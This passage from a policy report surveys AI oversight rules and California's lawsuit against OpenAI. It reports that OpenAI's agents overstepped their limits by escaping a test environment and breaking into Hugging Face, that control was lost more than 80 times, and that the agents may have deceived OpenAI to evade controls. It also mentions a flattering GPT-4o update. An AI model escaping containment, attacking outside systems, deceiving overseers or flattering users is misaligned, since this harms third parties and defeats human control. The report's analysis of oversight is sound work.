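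These duties are not yet in effect. They were due to start in August 2026, but the EU agreed to postpone them until December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and until August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. They also wouldn't have covered most of the failures described so far, since a system isn't classed as high-risk merely because it can do damage. OpenAI's agents were taking part in an internal hacking test, and the flattering GPT-4o update was to a general-purpose chatbot.

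Developers of general-purpose models have had separate duties since August 2025. Those with the most capable models must assess and reduce systemic risks (large-scale dangers to the public) and report serious incidents. The Act doesn't specify how many people should do this or what they may stop. But since August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to demand that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model in Europe. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. An outside body can therefore halt a release in Europe, although it can't stop a training run in California.

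The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models (2025) adds the detail on staffing and resources that the Act leaves out. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to assign responsibility for systemic risk at every level, from the board to operational staff, and to give those people enough staff, funding, information and computing power. The executive who monitors the company's risk management may not also run research or product development, which separates oversight from the incentive to release models more explicitly than any company's own framework does. Signatories also promise not to retaliate against workers who take concerns about systemic risk to the authorities.

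Signing the Code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it, xAI signed only the safety chapter and Meta refused. A signatory can use the Code to show that it meets its duties under the Act, which gives the promises some legal weight. But "enough" staff is a vague standard, and an official would need figures on alerts and reviewers that companies don't publish to apply it.

### SB 53 and the White House Accord

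California's approach relies more on disclosure. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, explain that SB 53 leaves companies to design their own risk management and publish the evidence for it, while government bodies check their claims. New York and Illinois have adopted similar approaches. SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework that covers internal governance and the risks of internal deployment. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, they must send the state a summary of their assessments of risks from internal use.

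A developer that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation. This makes a voluntary promise enforceable, but the company decides what to promise. A company that commits to pausing any run that sets off a critical alert can be fined for ignoring one, while a promise only to "review alerts appropriately" would be nearly impossible to break. If a delay costs $20 million, as in the earlier examples, a $1 million fine alone won't change the decision.

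Developers also have to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. It is debatable whether the Hugging Face break-in qualified. Nobody was hurt, so it might count only if the agents had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls in a way that materially raised the risk of a catastrophe. Singer and colleagues argue that California will have to make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents, and this case supports their argument.

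The federal government has relied on voluntary promises. In September 2026 several companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. President Trump asked them for "tremendous self-policing", but as of early November the administration had not explained how it would monitor them. Reuters reported on 3 December (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

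On that timetable, the companies will choose their auditors a month before the standards exist. Early auditors will have to write their own tests or accept the company's, which is the problem Cotra describes. The deadlines also leave open how large a safety team must be and whether it can delay a launch, so a company could comply with three people who write reports. Still, the Accord covers SpaceX, which owns xAI and has published less about its safety work than its main competitors, so even a weak requirement could make a difference there.

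| Rule | Staffing and authority | Status in December 2026 | Who can order a halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Trained overseers with authority and support | Law, but the duties start in December 2027 or later | National authorities; deployers must suspend risky use themselves |
| AI Act, general-purpose models | No specific rule | In force, with Commission enforcement since August 2026 | European Commission, within the EU |
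| EU Code of Practice | Assigned responsibility and adequate resources | Voluntary | Nobody under the Code itself |
| SB 53 | Whatever governance the company describes | In force since January 2026 | Nobody; the attorney general can seek fines |
| White House Accord | A safety team, an outside auditor and internal controls | Voluntary, with deadlines in December and January | Nobody |

The US government has other powers it could use against a release, such as export controls, but Congress did not write them to make companies act on safety warnings.

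### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

Courts may do more than these rules to change the consequences for a company of ignoring a warning. California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. The California Department of Justice's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses the company of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without the safeguards and monitoring needed to protect the public. The state therefore treats both the attack and the weak monitoring as part of the wrong.

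*California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the complaint also accuses OpenAI of ignoring obvious signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped their test environment. Attorney General Rob Bonta later wrote that the company "disregarded red flags" (*California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI*, The News International, 2026). The state says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing and then answered subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages.

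OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI developer has found. It pointed to its technical report, the independent investigation it commissioned and its stronger safeguards. No court has ruled on the allegations. But OpenAI conceded in August that it should have responded sooner to some early signals, and the state will presumably quote that admission.

*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that California wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the risky ones. The state also seeks civil penalties of $2,500 per violation. These would total $200,000 if each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, but could be far higher if the court counted every customer whom OpenAI had misled. The court-ordered changes probably matter more, because a judge could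 require OpenAI to monitor certain tests or stop running them until it does.

The suit could also affect companies that California hasn't sued. In the earlier example of a $20 million delay and a $500 million failure, a company that bears 40% of the loss holds a model when the chance of a real problem exceeds 10%. If the prospect of lawsuits raises its share to 60%, the threshold becomes:

20 / (0.6 × 500) ≈ 6.7%

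Other states are also putting pressure on OpenAI. Florida sued the company and Altman in June, alleging that they had ignored safety warnings from inside and outside OpenAI, as SiliconANGLE's *Florida AG sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) reported. A coalition of attorneys general has since demanded information about the Hugging Face breach, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

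A serious side effect of such lawsuits is that they can discourage written warnings and monitoring. A written warning is much easier to use in court than a spoken one, so lawyers may advise employees to write less, and managers may prefer not to monitor activity they would then have to explain. OpenAI published a detailed account of how its staff missed the signs, but the next company to have such an incident may publish nothing. California's claim about missing monitoring counters this incentive, because a company that kept no records could be liable for failing to monitor. Judges and regulators could also treat companies that find, stop and report their own incidents more leniently than those that wait for the victim to discover them.
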